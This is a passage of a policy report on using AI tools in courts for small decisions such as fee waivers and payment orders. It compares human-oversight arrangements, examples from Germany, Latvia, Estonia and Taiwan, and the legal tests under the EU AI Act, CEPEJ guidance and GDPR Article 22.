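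The case shows that a high-volume process can repeat one error for years even with a qualified person making every decision. A court planning to rely on individual sign-off for Tool B has to consider that possibility. The case also supports using software, because a simple program that compared each charge with the list of permitted offences could have stopped these prosecutions on the first day. It gives no evidence about how often AI makes mistakes, or whether a magistrate would check an AI recommendation more or less carefully than a prosecutor's papers.

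### How small decisions cause serious harm

The most obvious reason is the number of cases. On the invented figures, Tool B would wrongly recommend refusing 160 people a year, or 800 over five years. The mistakes might also fall mostly on one group. Suppose 120 of those 160 people receive the same disability payment, which the tool wrongly counts as income. The error rate among refusals would still be 4%, so a court that monitored only that rate would not notice the same group losing out every year. Twenty clerks, by contrast, are unlikely to make the same mistake unless they all follow the same faulty instruction.

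A small decision can also have consequences that only appear later. A debtor who misses a payment order may face enforcement costs on top of the debt. A fine for a criminal offence comes with a conviction, which the person may have to disclose to an employer. An applicant who cannot get a fee waiver may spend so long finding the money that the time limit for suing runs out. They could then lose a claim worth thousands over a fee of €100. It is hard to say how often such consequences occur, because a court's records normally end with the case.

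Correcting an error can take a long time, even after a court admits it. The hearings that voided the rail convictions ran from November 2024 to February 2025. HMCTS's *Train company prosecutions*, a courts service update dated 8 January 2026, describes letters about reimbursement as still in progress, nearly 17 months after the ruling. The legal correction took minutes, but the service then had to contact tens of thousands of people, work out what each had paid and return it. A team deciding whether errors are "easily corrected", as the Council on Criminal Justice requires for low risk, should take that work into account.

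Mistakes are also more likely to last if the people they affect cannot easily object. Fee waiver applicants say they are short of money, so few will have a lawyer. Some may not read the court's language well, or may assume that a computer-generated refusal must be right. The court will therefore hear about wrong refusals only from applicants who manage to challenge them. It may never hear about wrong grants, because an applicant who wrongly receives a waiver has no reason to complain.

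Court rules can add to the difficulty. A later railway ruling concerned passengers who had appealed against a penalty fare, an extra charge for travelling without a valid ticket. In *South Eastern Trains Limited -v- Nana Monteiro and also -v- Lejhae Levy*, Goldspring decided in February 2025 that a company may not prosecute such a passenger while the appeal is pending, unless it has cancelled the charge. If the company prosecutes anyway, the defendant has to raise the point and prove it. The court has no duty to look for it, and a conviction stands if nobody mentions the rule. A defendant with a lawyer may be able to manage this, but someone answering a form alone is unlikely to know that the defence exists.

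Finally, an administrative error can decide a case without anyone considering the merits. If Tool A labelled a defence as general correspondence, the filing could join the wrong queue and the deadline could pass. The claimant could then ask for judgment because the court's records show no defence. The defendant would lose because of a sorting error, although sorting is exempt from the high-risk rules.

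Address searches carry a similar danger. The European Commission lists finding delivery addresses and sending documents among the ancillary tasks that are not high-risk. If a tool picks an old address, the documents go to the wrong home and the court receives no reply. In a procedure like the single justice procedure, where a case can go ahead on the papers if the defendant doesn't respond, the person could be convicted without knowing it. The court must first be satisfied that the documents were served, but it could miss the error if it checks against the same address data.

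Translation is difficult to classify for a related reason. In a debt claim, the difference between "I owed him the money" and "I owe him the money" could settle the case. A translation tool looks technical, like transcription, but translators constantly resolve ambiguities. The European Commission also says that a system is likely to be high-risk if it goes beyond retrieving legal sources and assigns a meaning or resolves an ambiguity in them. Whatever the tool's class, a court should have a competent person check the passages on which the outcome depends.

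These examples suggest that the court needs a check wherever an unnoticed mistake by a tool in the lower-risk class could cause somebody to lose their case, even though the legal test does not require one.

### The case against strict classification

Court backlogs also harm people and weaken trust in the law, according to Adams Bhatti, who argues that AI could greatly help the justice system if deployed well. If strict rules keep a good tool out of use, applicants face the errors and delays of the existing process for longer. This harm is easy to overlook because no one blames a new tool for problems that existed before it.

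Tool B illustrates how much harm a delay could do. Suppose that clerks working alone take 30 days over each application and wrongly refuse 2% of the people who qualify. Tool B takes 5 days and, with nobody correcting it, wrongly refuses about 1%. There are 15,520 qualifying applicants a year. If safeguards meant to protect these applicants delayed the tool by a year, each of them would wait 25 days longer, and about 150 more would be wrongly refused than with the tool.

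The result reverses if clerks wrongly refuse only 0.5% of qualifying applicants, or about 78 people a year. Tool B on its own would then roughly double the number of wrongful refusals. The court cannot know which assumption is right until it measures how often its clerks wrongly refuse applicants. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends a pilot that compares the system with current practice, including for low-risk systems, so the court would still need that comparison if it put Tool B in the lower class.

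The higher class does add work. For substantial-risk systems, the Council on Criminal Justice recommends a formal legal analysis, a human rights impact assessment, independent validation, a community advisory committee, an analysis of alternatives without AI, and a full reassessment every year. Much of this work takes about as long for a court with 500 applications a year as for one with 20,000, so a small court might reasonably give up on a tool that would have helped its applicants. The Council leaves open whether professional associations, states or regions should provide shared reviews and technical help. Without such support, the objection is strongest for small courts.

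The objection is weaker against the AI Act's boundary. High-risk systems are legal, and the European Commission presents the closed list as a way to spare most systems unnecessary burdens. Much of the work that delays cases also falls outside the high-risk class. Under the draft, a court could use AI to return incomplete forms, sort claims, check payments, extract the parties' names for a summons and send out documents. If waiver applications take 30 days mainly because half of them arrive without proof of income, a tool that flags missing documents might save more time than Tool B, with much less risk.

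This will not help where the decision itself causes the delay, for example because one judge has to read thousands of nearly identical applications. There the court has to weigh the burden of the safeguards against the harm of waiting. Putting the tool in a lower risk class would hide that choice without removing the errors. A better way to save time is for several courts using the same version of Tool B to commission one independent validation together. Each court could then run a short pilot on its own applications to see whether local rules or applicants change the results.

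## Choosing what the human does

A risk class determines which duties a court has, but the court must still decide what a clerk does when Tool B recommends a refusal. It does so by choosing when a person looks at the case and how much the software has done by then. Most systems follow one of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation only | Finds, sorts or summarises material | Makes the whole decision |
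| Check afterwards | Looks for possible mistakes in a finished decision | Decides first, then considers any flag |
| Recommendation | Proposes an answer in every case | Decides every case with the proposal in view |
| Automatic grants | Grants clear applications | Decides every application that might end in refusal |
| Challenge only | Decides every case | Hears the people who object |

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses AI only for preparation. Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, reports that Rodriguez feeds the court filings into a tool that produces a timeline of the case and the parties' claims for him to review. He says the same job would take his law clerks 30 minutes to an hour. This arrangement is the easiest to defend because the judge keeps the whole decision. It still carries some risk, because a timeline that omits an event can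 look coherent to anyone who doesn't check the filings.

In a check afterwards, software reviews a decision that a person has already made, for example by flagging a clerk's refusal of a waiver as out of line with the office's other decisions. The clerk forms a view before seeing any output, which leaves less room for automation bias. But the court saves no time, because staff do all the work they did before and then deal with the flags. This suits a court that worries more about inconsistency than delay.

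When the tool makes a recommendation in every case, a clerk who examines each application as thoroughly as before saves no time, while one who relies on the recommendation works faster but misses some of its errors. The court gains most if the tool makes the examination easier, for example by showing the payslip an income figure came from.

Automatic grants make sense when wrong grants and wrong refusals harm different parties. Tool B's wrong grants cost the court, while its wrong refusals hurt applicants, so the software may grant on its own but only a person may refuse. Automatic grants rarely work in disputes between private parties, because a decision that favours one is usually a loss for the other.

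Challenge only is the fastest and cheapest arrangement. It depends on people receiving the decision, understanding it and replying in time. The invented figures for Tool B show how much the last three arrangements differ:

| Arrangement for Tool B | Applications a person examines first | Wrong grants nobody examines | Wrong refusals nobody examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
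| Automatic grants | 4,000 | 640 | 0 |
| Challenge only | 0 | 640 | 120, if one in four wrongly refused applicants objects |

The zeros are less reassuring than they look, because a clerk can examine a wrong recommendation and still accept it.

### "In the loop", "on the loop" and "in command"

Policies often describe the human role with one of three stock phrases, which Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) define in *AI and Human Oversight*. A human "in the loop" takes an active part in the system's decisions and corrects its output as it works. A human "on the loop" monitors a system that runs independently and steps in when something looks wrong or the system flags a case it cannot handle. A human "in command" has ultimate authority over the system and its objectives. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend keeping a human in the loop for high and medium risks and on the loop for low risks.

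A clerk who must accept or reject a recommendation is "in the loop". When grants are automatic, staff are in the loop for refusals and "on the loop" for grants. A challenge-only system counts as on the loop only if somebody monitors the results, and a court that just waits for objections is doing less than that. Neither phrase fits well when the software only prepares a decision or checks it afterwards, because the person decides and the software assists. To be "in command", the head of a court should be able to switch off any of these systems.

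Even careful definitions leave phrases like "in the loop" and "in command" vague. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate "in command" with a researcher who reviews an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial and approves, changes or rejects them. That role is hard to distinguish from being in the loop. If a court's policy promises only "a human in the loop", the court has not specified what the person will see, or whether they will see it before the decision takes effect.

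Linking each phrase to a risk level causes a further problem for Tool B, because the whole tool gets a single level though its decisions differ in risk. If that level is high, a person would have to take part in all 20,000 decisions, including the 16,000 grants, where a mistake does the applicant no harm.

### Payment orders in Germany and Latvia

Courts have gone furthest with automation in payment orders, where the software mostly applies fixed rules.

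All German states process payment orders by machine under largely uniform rules, according to the state justice administrations' guide, *Die maschinelle Bearbeitung der gerichtlichen Mahnverfahren*. Lawyers and registered debt collectors have had to file in machine-readable form since December 2008 (Nitschke, *Mahnverfahren wird elektronischer*, 2019). The program checks the form of the application, but nobody examines whether the debt exists. Applications that the machine cannot process go to a *Rechtspfleger*, whom Šijanski and Barber's older English account of the procedure describes as a senior, legally educated court officer who is not a judge.

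The debtor reaches a human by objecting. Germany's Code of Civil Procedure allows two weeks for this and requires no reasons. Either side can then have the case transferred to a court for ordinary proceedings. If the debtor stays silent, the creditor can apply for an enforcement order, which gives the debtor another two weeks to object.

Under amendments in force since 1 July 2026, Latvian courts can rule on simple debts of up to €15,000 without a judge assessing each case, according to the Latvian parliament's notice *Rulings on certain simple debt recovery cases to be automated* (2026). Documents such as a contract or invoice must support the claim, and the procedure excludes joint debts.

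The system fetches the debtor's registered address from state records and rejects the application if there is none, or if the debtor has died or is officially abroad, according to bb.lv's *За вашими долгами идут роботы* (2026), a Russian-language news report. If the application proceeds, the debtor has 30 days to respond, up from 14. Tiesu administrācija, Latvia's court administration, lists four possible answers: accept the debt, deny it, accept part of it, or show proof of payment. Debtors can reply through an online portal, by email, by post or in person. If the debtor objects, the creditor has to bring an ordinary claim.

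If the debtor does not reply, Latvia's system generates a decision within seven days of the deadline, according to bb.lv. An electronic seal replaces the judge's signature. The court can correct mistakes on its own initiative or at a party's request, so people still have a role after the decision is issued. In June 2026, CEPEJ knew of no decision process in justice that ran without any human supervision, but Latvia has since come close to having one.

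According to the report in bb.lv, "neural networks" do the work. The parliament's notice mentions only criteria clearly defined in law, which sounds more like a fixed-rule program. The reform automated the judge's check, which was already narrow. The Supreme Court of Latvia's *Chapter 50[1]. Enforcement of Obligations according to warning procedures* includes a January 2024 decision that a court in this procedure only has to check whether the application meets the formal requirements.

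It is too early to tell how well this works. Applications filed by 30 June stay under the old rules, according to BDO's *Newsletter July*, and debtors have 30 days to answer, so the first automated decisions are unlikely to have appeared before August. The longer deadline addresses a known fault in the old rules. A registered letter could wait at the post office for up to 30 days, bb.lv reports, and someone who collected it on the last day might already have missed the deadline to object.

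### Estonia's "robot judge"

Estonia never built the "robot judge" it is famous for. In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that the country was designing one for small claims. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the article misleading and said that no such project, or even ambition, had existed in the public sector.

In Estonia, a payment-order department in one courthouse handled around half of the country's civil cases. Its software tracked deadlines, then generated and sent the documents. Court officials ran the procedure and checked some details by hand, such as debtors' addresses. Härmand (2023), in *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements*, dates this semi-automatic procedure to 2006. If a debtor objects, a judge hears the dispute as an ordinary case.

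The ministry did plan to automate payment orders further, which may explain why the story lasted. The chair of Tallinn Administrative Court said in June 2026 that Estonian courts do not use AI to draft decisions, according to ERR News' *Estonian court fines plaintiffs over false AI-generated claims*.

### Drafting tools in Germany and Taiwan

Some German courts receive thousands of nearly identical claims, for example from air passengers seeking compensation. Two tools help judges handle them. OLGA sorts cases and extracts data from them, according to SCC Online, so it only prepares material for the judge. Frauke helps with drafting. It turns earlier rulings into ready-made passages, and the judge assembles a judgment from them after deciding the case. The Frankfurt District Court has tested Frauke on air-passenger cases, according to *Why AI shouldn't decide simple court cases* (Stuff, 2026,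 first published by The Conversation).

That order of work protects the judge's independence, though perhaps not completely. If ready-made passages exist only for the usual outcomes, a judge who wants to rule differently has to write the reasons from scratch. On a busy day, that gives the judge a small incentive to treat the case as a usual one.

Taiwan has piloted a tool that drafts the judgment before the judge decides. It covers drink-driving cases and charges of aiding and abetting fraud, and produces a complete draft with the facts, legal reasoning, citations and verdict. The judge reviews the draft and can issue it unchanged. The parties have a human judge from the start, as they do in Frankfurt, but a Frankfurt judge rules before the text appears. CEPEJ's guidelines limit generative AI to technical support where a person's liberty is at stake, so the Taiwanese tool would exceed them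 in any case that could end in prison.

### An AI arbitrator that both sides choose

In arbitration, the parties agree to let someone other than a court settle their dispute privately. The American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely on paper. The AI proposes an award, and a human arbitrator reviews it before it becomes final. In this report's terms, the AI makes a recommendation in every case.

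The main difference from a court is that both sides have to opt in. Unlike a defendant in court, someone who freely chooses this process has little reason to complain about the lack of a traditional hearing. Courts can set aside arbitration awards only on narrow grounds, so the arbitrator's review may be the last time anyone examines the merits.

### The case for letting AI decide simple disputes

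Some senior judges in England are open to using AI for simple decisions. Geoffrey Vos, the country's second most senior judge, said in a November 2024 speech that AI could save time and money on "broadly mechanical decisions", such as calculating a pension or lost earnings. He also called for a discussion of whether this would violate human rights. High Court judge Joanna Smith told a London conference that AI could decide straightforward traffic or parking disputes (Janes, 2026, *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*).

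The first argument for automation is capacity. Latvian courts received more than 205,000 payment-order applications last year, two and a half times as many as in 2023, according to bb.lv. The parliament expects automation to give judges more time for complex civil cases. Software also costs little for each additional case and treats identical facts the same way, which tired clerks may not.

Access to justice may be the strongest argument for letting AI decide small claims. Suppose a decorator is owed €300 but does not sue because it would take months and cost too much. The decorator currently gets no decision at all, so an AI decision should be compared with no decision rather than with a careful judgment. A quick answer with a modest error rate could be an improvement, provided the customer can contest it.

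However, bulk filers may benefit most from cheap debt procedures. *Effective Protection of Consumers by the UCTD in Order for Payment Procedure*, an article on the EU directive against unfair contract terms, notes that creditors use the Estonian procedure against consumers very often, and that the court usually does not assess substantial evidence. A court that wants to widen access should therefore look at who files the new claims as well as how many it can process.

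Courts can also save time by having judges decide simple cases at short oral hearings. In ERR News' *Case load rises, court delays worsen in Estonia in 2025*, Villu Kõve, president of Estonia's Supreme Court, describes visits to Ireland and Norway, where judges settle some simple cases this way in as little as five minutes. He was told that one judge can handle up to 140 cases a day, but that would take nearly twelve hours at five minutes each, so the figure should be treated with caution. Still, Kõve concedes that despite their worn buildings and old equipment, these courts often work far more efficiently than Estonia's highly digital ones, where civil cases took an average of 129 days in 2025. Before buying a decision tool, a court could test whether short hearings would clear the same backlog.

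### Who decides that a case is simple

A doctoral researcher at the University of Galway, writing in The Conversation, objects to the category of "simple, routine or mechanical" cases because putting a case in it is already a human decision. A benefits dispute that looks straightforward on paper may matter enormously to the claimant, and software that receives only the paperwork may have no way to find out what is missing from it.

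For example, Estonian courts stopped processing payment orders for consumer credit after judges concluded that the procedure was unsuitable for such claims, according to ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*. The procedure, which is open to claims of up to €8,000, looks mechanical, but it gave the court no way to check whether lenders had followed the rules on responsible lending, and many had not. A program that checked only the form and the deadline would have continued to issue the orders.

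Baltic News' *Payday lenders do not fear collapse after courts stop processing payment orders* reports that the lenders want clear, automatic checks on responsible lending. This might work for some rules, such as the requirement to obtain proof of income. It would be much harder to automate judging whether the lender should have realised that the borrower could not repay.

An article in the Yearbook of Estonian Courts takes the opposite view of professional judgement, arguing that many people mistake their routine work for creative work. That is probably true of some court staff. But the article's examples (monitoring court-fee payments, setting trial dates and forwarding simple correspondence) support automating clerical work. They provide little evidence about whether a machine should decide who owes money.

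The Conversation article also predicts that the savings may not materialize, because generative AI needs constant oversight and people who distrust it will appeal more often. Both effects are plausible, but the article gives no figures for either. A pilot could measure them by comparing appeal rates and staff hours per case with those under the existing process.

### The right to a human judge

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights does not explicitly require the tribunal to be human, presumably because nobody drafting it in 1950 imagined any other kind. CEPEJ's position is that effective access to a human judge is always guaranteed. Its guidelines on generative AI add that states should prohibit the total automation of judicial decisions.

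"Access" could mean that a human judge decides every case, or that anyone who asks for a judge gets one. Payment-order procedures have long relied on the second meaning, since a debtor gets a judge only by objecting. CEPEJ's guidelines come closer to the first. They allow AI to propose drafts in highly standardised procedures only if a person analyses the case and approves every output. This permits AI recommendations but rules out leaving human review until someone challenges a decision. It would also rule out automatic grants wherever national law treats the grant as a judicial decision.

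The guidelines cover only generative AI, so they do not directly address a fixed-rule program such as Germany's. That limit makes some sense because a legislature can debate a written rule before any court applies it. But the kind of software that issued the order makes no difference to a debtor who never received the warning letter.

National constitutions may set stricter limits. *Robot judge*, the law firm Ellex's summary of an article by Karl Joonas Kendla, explains that Estonia's "monopoly of justice" reserves judicial decisions for human judges. Brazil's rules prohibit tools whose results users cannot change. Data-protection law can also restrict decisions made solely by automated means.

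The Conversation article warns of a two-tier system, in which some people present their case to a judge and others get a machine, and argues that only the first group would be exercising its Article 6 right. Courts already have tiers. Officials without a judge's powers process payment orders in Estonia and Germany, and in England a single magistrate tries minor charges from the case papers alone. These examples weaken the claim that automation would create a new divide, but they don't show that the existing one is fair.

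Whether the lower tier is acceptable depends on how easily people can leave it. If a debtor can get a judge by ticking a box, without paying a fee or giving reasons, the machine decides only for those who accept its answer or fail to respond. Those who fail to respond are the main concern, because they will include people who have moved house, cannot read the letter or are too ill to deal with it, and who are likely to need a human more than most. A court could reduce the harm by sending a second notice through a different channel, and by reopening a case free of charge when someone shows they never received the first notice.

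### A rule for choosing

For most small decisions, a court can choose an oversight arrangement by asking three questions. It should ask them about each step a tool takes, because the steps may have different consequences.

1. Does the answer require discretion? If someone must weigh hardship, credibility or competing accounts, a person should decide, and AI should only prepare material or check afterwards. A recommendation is a fallback for when the caseload makes this impossible, and the court should then measure whether staff correct the wrong ones.
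2. Who bears an error that nobody notices? If only the court loses, the software can act without prior review. If a person in the case loses, someone should examine it first, unless the answer to the next question is a clear yes.
3. Can the court completely reverse the error, and will the affected person find out in time to ask? Challenge only is reasonable if both are true and a simple objection brings a human.

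Payment orders pass this test only if the debtor receives the warning and the claim actually depends on formal conditions. They fail it for consumer credit that requires an assessment of the loan.

Labelling documents, as Tool A does, takes little discretion. Court staff can fix most errors in a few minutes by moving the filing to the right queue, so a clerk does not need to check each label before it is used. But if the tool mislabels a defence, the defendant could lose the case before anyone notices. To prevent this, a clerk should open every filing in the case and look for a defence before the court gives judgment against a defendant who seems not to have replied.

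For Tool B, the human's role depends on whether the decision is to grant or refuse a waiver. Granting one to someone whose verified income and savings fall below fixed limits requires no discretion, and the court bears the cost of a mistake. If the average fee is €100, the 640 wrong grants cost the court €64,000 a year. Finding them would mean examining 16,000 applications, so even a review that caught every error would save money only if it cost less than €4 per application. On those figures, automatic grants are the better choice. The court should still recheck a random sample, in case applicants learn which answers produce a waiver.

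A clerk should decide any application that Tool B recommends refusing. An applicant just above the income limit may have medical costs or debts that the rules allow the clerk to consider, and a court that reverses a wrong refusal after the time limit for suing has passed may not be able to restore the claim. The clerk should decide from the evidence, without seeing the tool's recommendation. If the queue contains only likely refusals, the clerk can still guess the recommendation. Mixing in some applications that the tool would have granted makes that guess less reliable.

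If national law allows only a judge to decide on fee waivers, the court cannot grant them automatically. Tool B could then check that each application is complete and list the income figures beside the documents that prove them, leaving every decision to the judge.

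## What makes human review meaningful

Review is meaningful when a person examines the case and has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. The file may not show whether this happened. When a clerk follows Tool B's recommendation to refuse a fee waiver, the file may look the same whether the clerk read every payslip or only clicked a button. To find out, a court has to turn the definition into conditions that somebody can check.

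### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Most of Article 14's oversight requirements for high-risk systems concern how the provider builds the product. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally and stay aware of automation bias. DATUREX, a data-protection consultancy, reprints the rest of the list, which says overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard, override or reverse it in any particular situation, and bring the system to a safe stop. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* explains that, where appropriate, the system must also have built-in limits that it cannot override itself.

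Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the court, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must use the system according to the provider's instructions. These duties start with the other Annex III rules in December 2027.

A provider and a court could both do what these articles list without improving any decisions. For example, the provider could add an override button and the court could train a clerk, but the clerk may have too many cases to have time to use the button. A regulator could argue that this is not the effective oversight Article 14 requires, but it would have little to measure. Neither article specifies how long a review should take, requires a person to examine every output of a court tool, or sets a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

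### Seven conditions a court can check

Other standards are more specific. The Council on Criminal Justice defines meaningful human oversight by six features: access to information, sufficient time, training, authority to override, documentation and accountability. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) takes four necessary conditions from earlier research: the reviewer must have a way to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing the risks to the people affected. CEPEJ puts more weight on protecting judges from pressure to follow the software.

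Together these sources give seven conditions. None of the standards prescribes a test for each condition, so the table lists evidence that a court could reasonably look for.

| Condition | Evidence that the court meets it | What its absence looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Reviewers can find the document behind every figure the tool used | The screen shows a name and the word "refuse" |
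| Time | The staffing plan allows the minutes a full examination takes | One person closes hundreds of cases in an afternoon |
| Competence | Reviewers spot planted errors in practice cases | Staff can operate the tool but cannot name a mistake it makes |
| Authority | Past departures from the output took effect | Disagreeing needs a manager's approval and agreeing does not |
| Independence | Targets and appraisals treat agreement and disagreement alike | Managers question only the people who disagree |
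| Record | The file shows the output, the evidence and the reviewer's reasons | The file holds a result and a signature |
| Named person | Staff know which official can suspend the tool | The clerk, the IT department and the vendor each name one of the others |

The conditions depend on one another, because a well-informed clerk without authority can't stop an error. Meeting all seven doesn't prove that reviewers catch mistakes, which has to be measured separately.

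### Information and time

CEPEJ asks that AI systems indicate the specific source of each statement they generate. It also says courts should use only interpretable models, which reveal how they reach a result. Taken literally, the second rule would exclude today's large language models, although they are the main subject of the guidelines. The EDPS describes such models as difficult to interpret even for experts. It prefers interpretable models for high-stakes decisions but warns that a simple, plausible explanation can make people trust a wrong answer. Brazil's National Council of Justice asks for explanations only where they are technically feasible.

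A link from the income figure to the payslip is more useful to a clerk reviewing fee waivers than an explanation of how the model works. The clerk also needs material that the tool didn't use. If Tool B processes only the boxes on the form, an applicant's letter about medical bills may be the best evidence that its recommendation is wrong, and a clerk who sees only the form will miss that evidence.

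Time is the easiest condition to check because the check is mostly arithmetic. If a full examination takes 15 minutes, Tool B's 4,000 recommended refusals need 1,000 hours of review a year. A court that has set aside 200 hours has allowed three minutes per application, and training will not compensate for the missing time.

Computer logs can show whether reviewers use the time they have, but an application may stay open on the screen while the clerk answers the phone, and a quick decision may be right in an obvious case. It is fairer to compare review times with how long similar applications took before the court adopted the tool. If staff used to need 12 minutes and now need 40 seconds, the court should find out which part of the examination they have dropped.

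### Competence and authority

A reviewer of Tool B has to know the rules on fee waivers and how the tool fails. The EDPS advises organisations to show staff a sample of real failures during training, explain the tool's limits, and tell them which kind of error matters more. It also calls for criteria for discretionary decisions, because a reviewer cannot tell that a recommendation is wrong without knowing what makes a decision good.

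Courts in Spain's Basque Country adopted a police tool that scores the risk of serious violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the scores and were unsure how to use them, and people sometimes followed the tool uncritically.

CEPEJ describes a "bubble effect", in which a judge is so impressed by a tool that they stop consulting the original case-law databases. A court can check for this by giving reviewers some old cases in which the tool was wrong and seeing what they do, but not by looking at attendance records from a training course.

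A reviewer's formal authority to override a tool is also weak evidence that review is meaningful. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three groups, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A court should therefore look at what happened after past disagreements, including whether a manager later restored the tool's answer.

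The share of recommendations that reviewers accept is harder to interpret. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this could reflect trust in the tool but raises questions about independent judgement. On the invented figures for Tool B, 4% of the recommended refusals are wrong, so a perfect clerk would accept 96% of them. A clerk who overturned the same number of correct refusals and accepted all the wrong ones would have the same rate. To interpret the rate, the court therefore needs to know which recommendations were wrong.

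### Pressure to agree

A reviewer may have every formal power to overrule the software and still find it safer to go along with it. A clerk who wrongly refuses a waiver on Tool B's advice can put part of the blame on the tool, but a clerk who departs from the advice and is wrong has to explain the mistake alone.

Managers can weaken human review without giving instructions about individual cases. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because internal targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

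Of these sources, only the EDPS makes the reviewer's intentions a separate condition for meaningful review. Intentions matter because a clerk who wants to protect the court's fee income may examine the file carefully and still resolve every doubt against the applicant. A court cannot audit intentions, so it has to look at incentives instead. The EDPS notes that time limits, cost limits and profit targets often shape what reviewers try to achieve. Useful evidence would include targets, appraisal forms and the emails managers send when the queue grows.

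CEPEJ's guidelines also say that designers should not try to make AI output as persuasive as possible, because judges might then follow it for the wrong reasons. They add that judges should not have to do anything to activate the system, and that procedural law should determine its use in advance. This is compatible with a judge's right to opt out if the tool is on by default and the judge can switch it off. Most judges would still see the tool's suggestions, so this default suits document search better than recommendations.

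### Records and responsibility

The sources disagree most clearly on whether reviewers should explain why they override an AI system. The Council on Criminal Justice wants agencies to document every override and the operator's reasons for it. CEPEJ says judges need not justify departing from a system's output, and that designers should remove any mechanism that pressures them to justify it.

Without a record of when reviewers override the AI, the court cannot learn which recommendations its staff distrust, and an applicant who appeals has less information to support their case. But if disagreeing means filling in a text box and agreeing takes one click, a busy reviewer has a reason to agree.

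The conflict is limited, because CEPEJ's rule protects judges and most reviewers of fee waivers are clerks. Even for judges, a court can largely avoid it by having every reviewer record the main reason for every decision in the queue, whether or not it matches the recommendation. Software could then count the departures without anyone having to explain them. This takes longer than recording overrides alone, but it also produces reasons for the cases in which the reviewer agreed, where unnoticed errors are most likely.

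The standards differ on disclosure too. CEPEJ wants the parties told about generative AI, but in Brazil the judge chooses whether to mention it in the decision, though the court's internal system must automatically record the use for monitoring and audit. Paraguay's Supreme Court expects courts to disclose AI use, particularly where it influences an outcome, according to CADE Project's *Paraguay adopts AI rules for courts, emphasising human oversight and transparency*. The same article links Paraguay's approach to UNESCO's guidance, which promotes auditability, meaning that an outsider can examine how a system works and what it did. An internal log helps auditors, but not parties who don't know it exists.

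Someone must also be accountable for the system as a whole. The Council on Criminal Justice tells agencies to designate officials who are publicly accountable for each system. Brazil requires courts to publish the names of those responsible, the costs, and the intended and actual results. CEPEJ holds judges solely responsible for their decisions but makes the state liable for damage that AI causes.

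The EDPS warns against using the reviewer as a scapegoat. If a clerk with three minutes per application misses an error, the useful question is who set that limit. A fair division of responsibility is for the reviewer to answer for the decision in the case and the named official to answer for the reviewer's working conditions.

### When a signature does not count

Data-protection law gives these conditions legal force even where Article 14 doesn't apply. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions cover explicit consent, contracts that require such a decision, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A court would normally have to rely on the last exception.

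Refusing a fee waiver very probably has a legal or similarly significant effect under Article 22 of the GDPR, since it can decide whether somebody can sue. The argument will therefore usually be about whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. Guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018 say that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the automated result without any real influence on it, the decision is still treated as solely automated.

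Tool B's recommendations could reach a clerk in several ways:

- The clerk approves 200 refusals with one click. The decisions are automated, whatever the signature suggests.
- The clerk opens each application, but only to check that the form is complete. Nobody has examined whether the applicant qualifies, so the result is probably the same.
- The clerk reads the documents but must follow the recommendation unless a manager agrees otherwise. The clerk lacks authority, and the decision counts as human only if the manager examines the case.
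- The clerk reads the documents, could grant the waiver alone and decides that the tool is right. This is human involvement, even though the outcome matches the recommendation.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA scored how likely they were to repay. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was poor. The judges were concerned that people would be less protected if only the lender's step counted, because the agency would fall outside Article 22 and the lender might not be able to explain the score.

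The ruling makes it risky to rely on clerks having the final say over Tool B's recommendations. If clerks refuse nearly everyone the tool recommends refusing, an applicant could argue that the recommendation was the real decision. The comparison isn't perfect, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, whereas a court may run the tool and make the decision itself. High agreement may also just mean the tool is accurate. The best defence is evidence that clerks work from the documents and change the outcome when the documents require it. The EDPS, which offers no legal interpretation, similarly advises organisations to treat a system as if it were acting on its own where reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations.

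Automatic grants also need a legal basis. Article 22 does not require a decision to be harmful, so a court that lets Tool B grant waivers without review should first find the national law that authorises this. Small fines may instead come under the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which applies in place of the GDPR when authorities handle personal data to prosecute or punish offences. The directive restricts solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect.

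National law may also restrict an applicant's rights under the GDPR to protect judicial independence and court proceedings. Ordinary data-protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so the applicant may have to complain to a body within the judiciary. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so a court should check the current text before relying on it.

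### The United Kingdom's newer test

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The rules took effect in February 2026.

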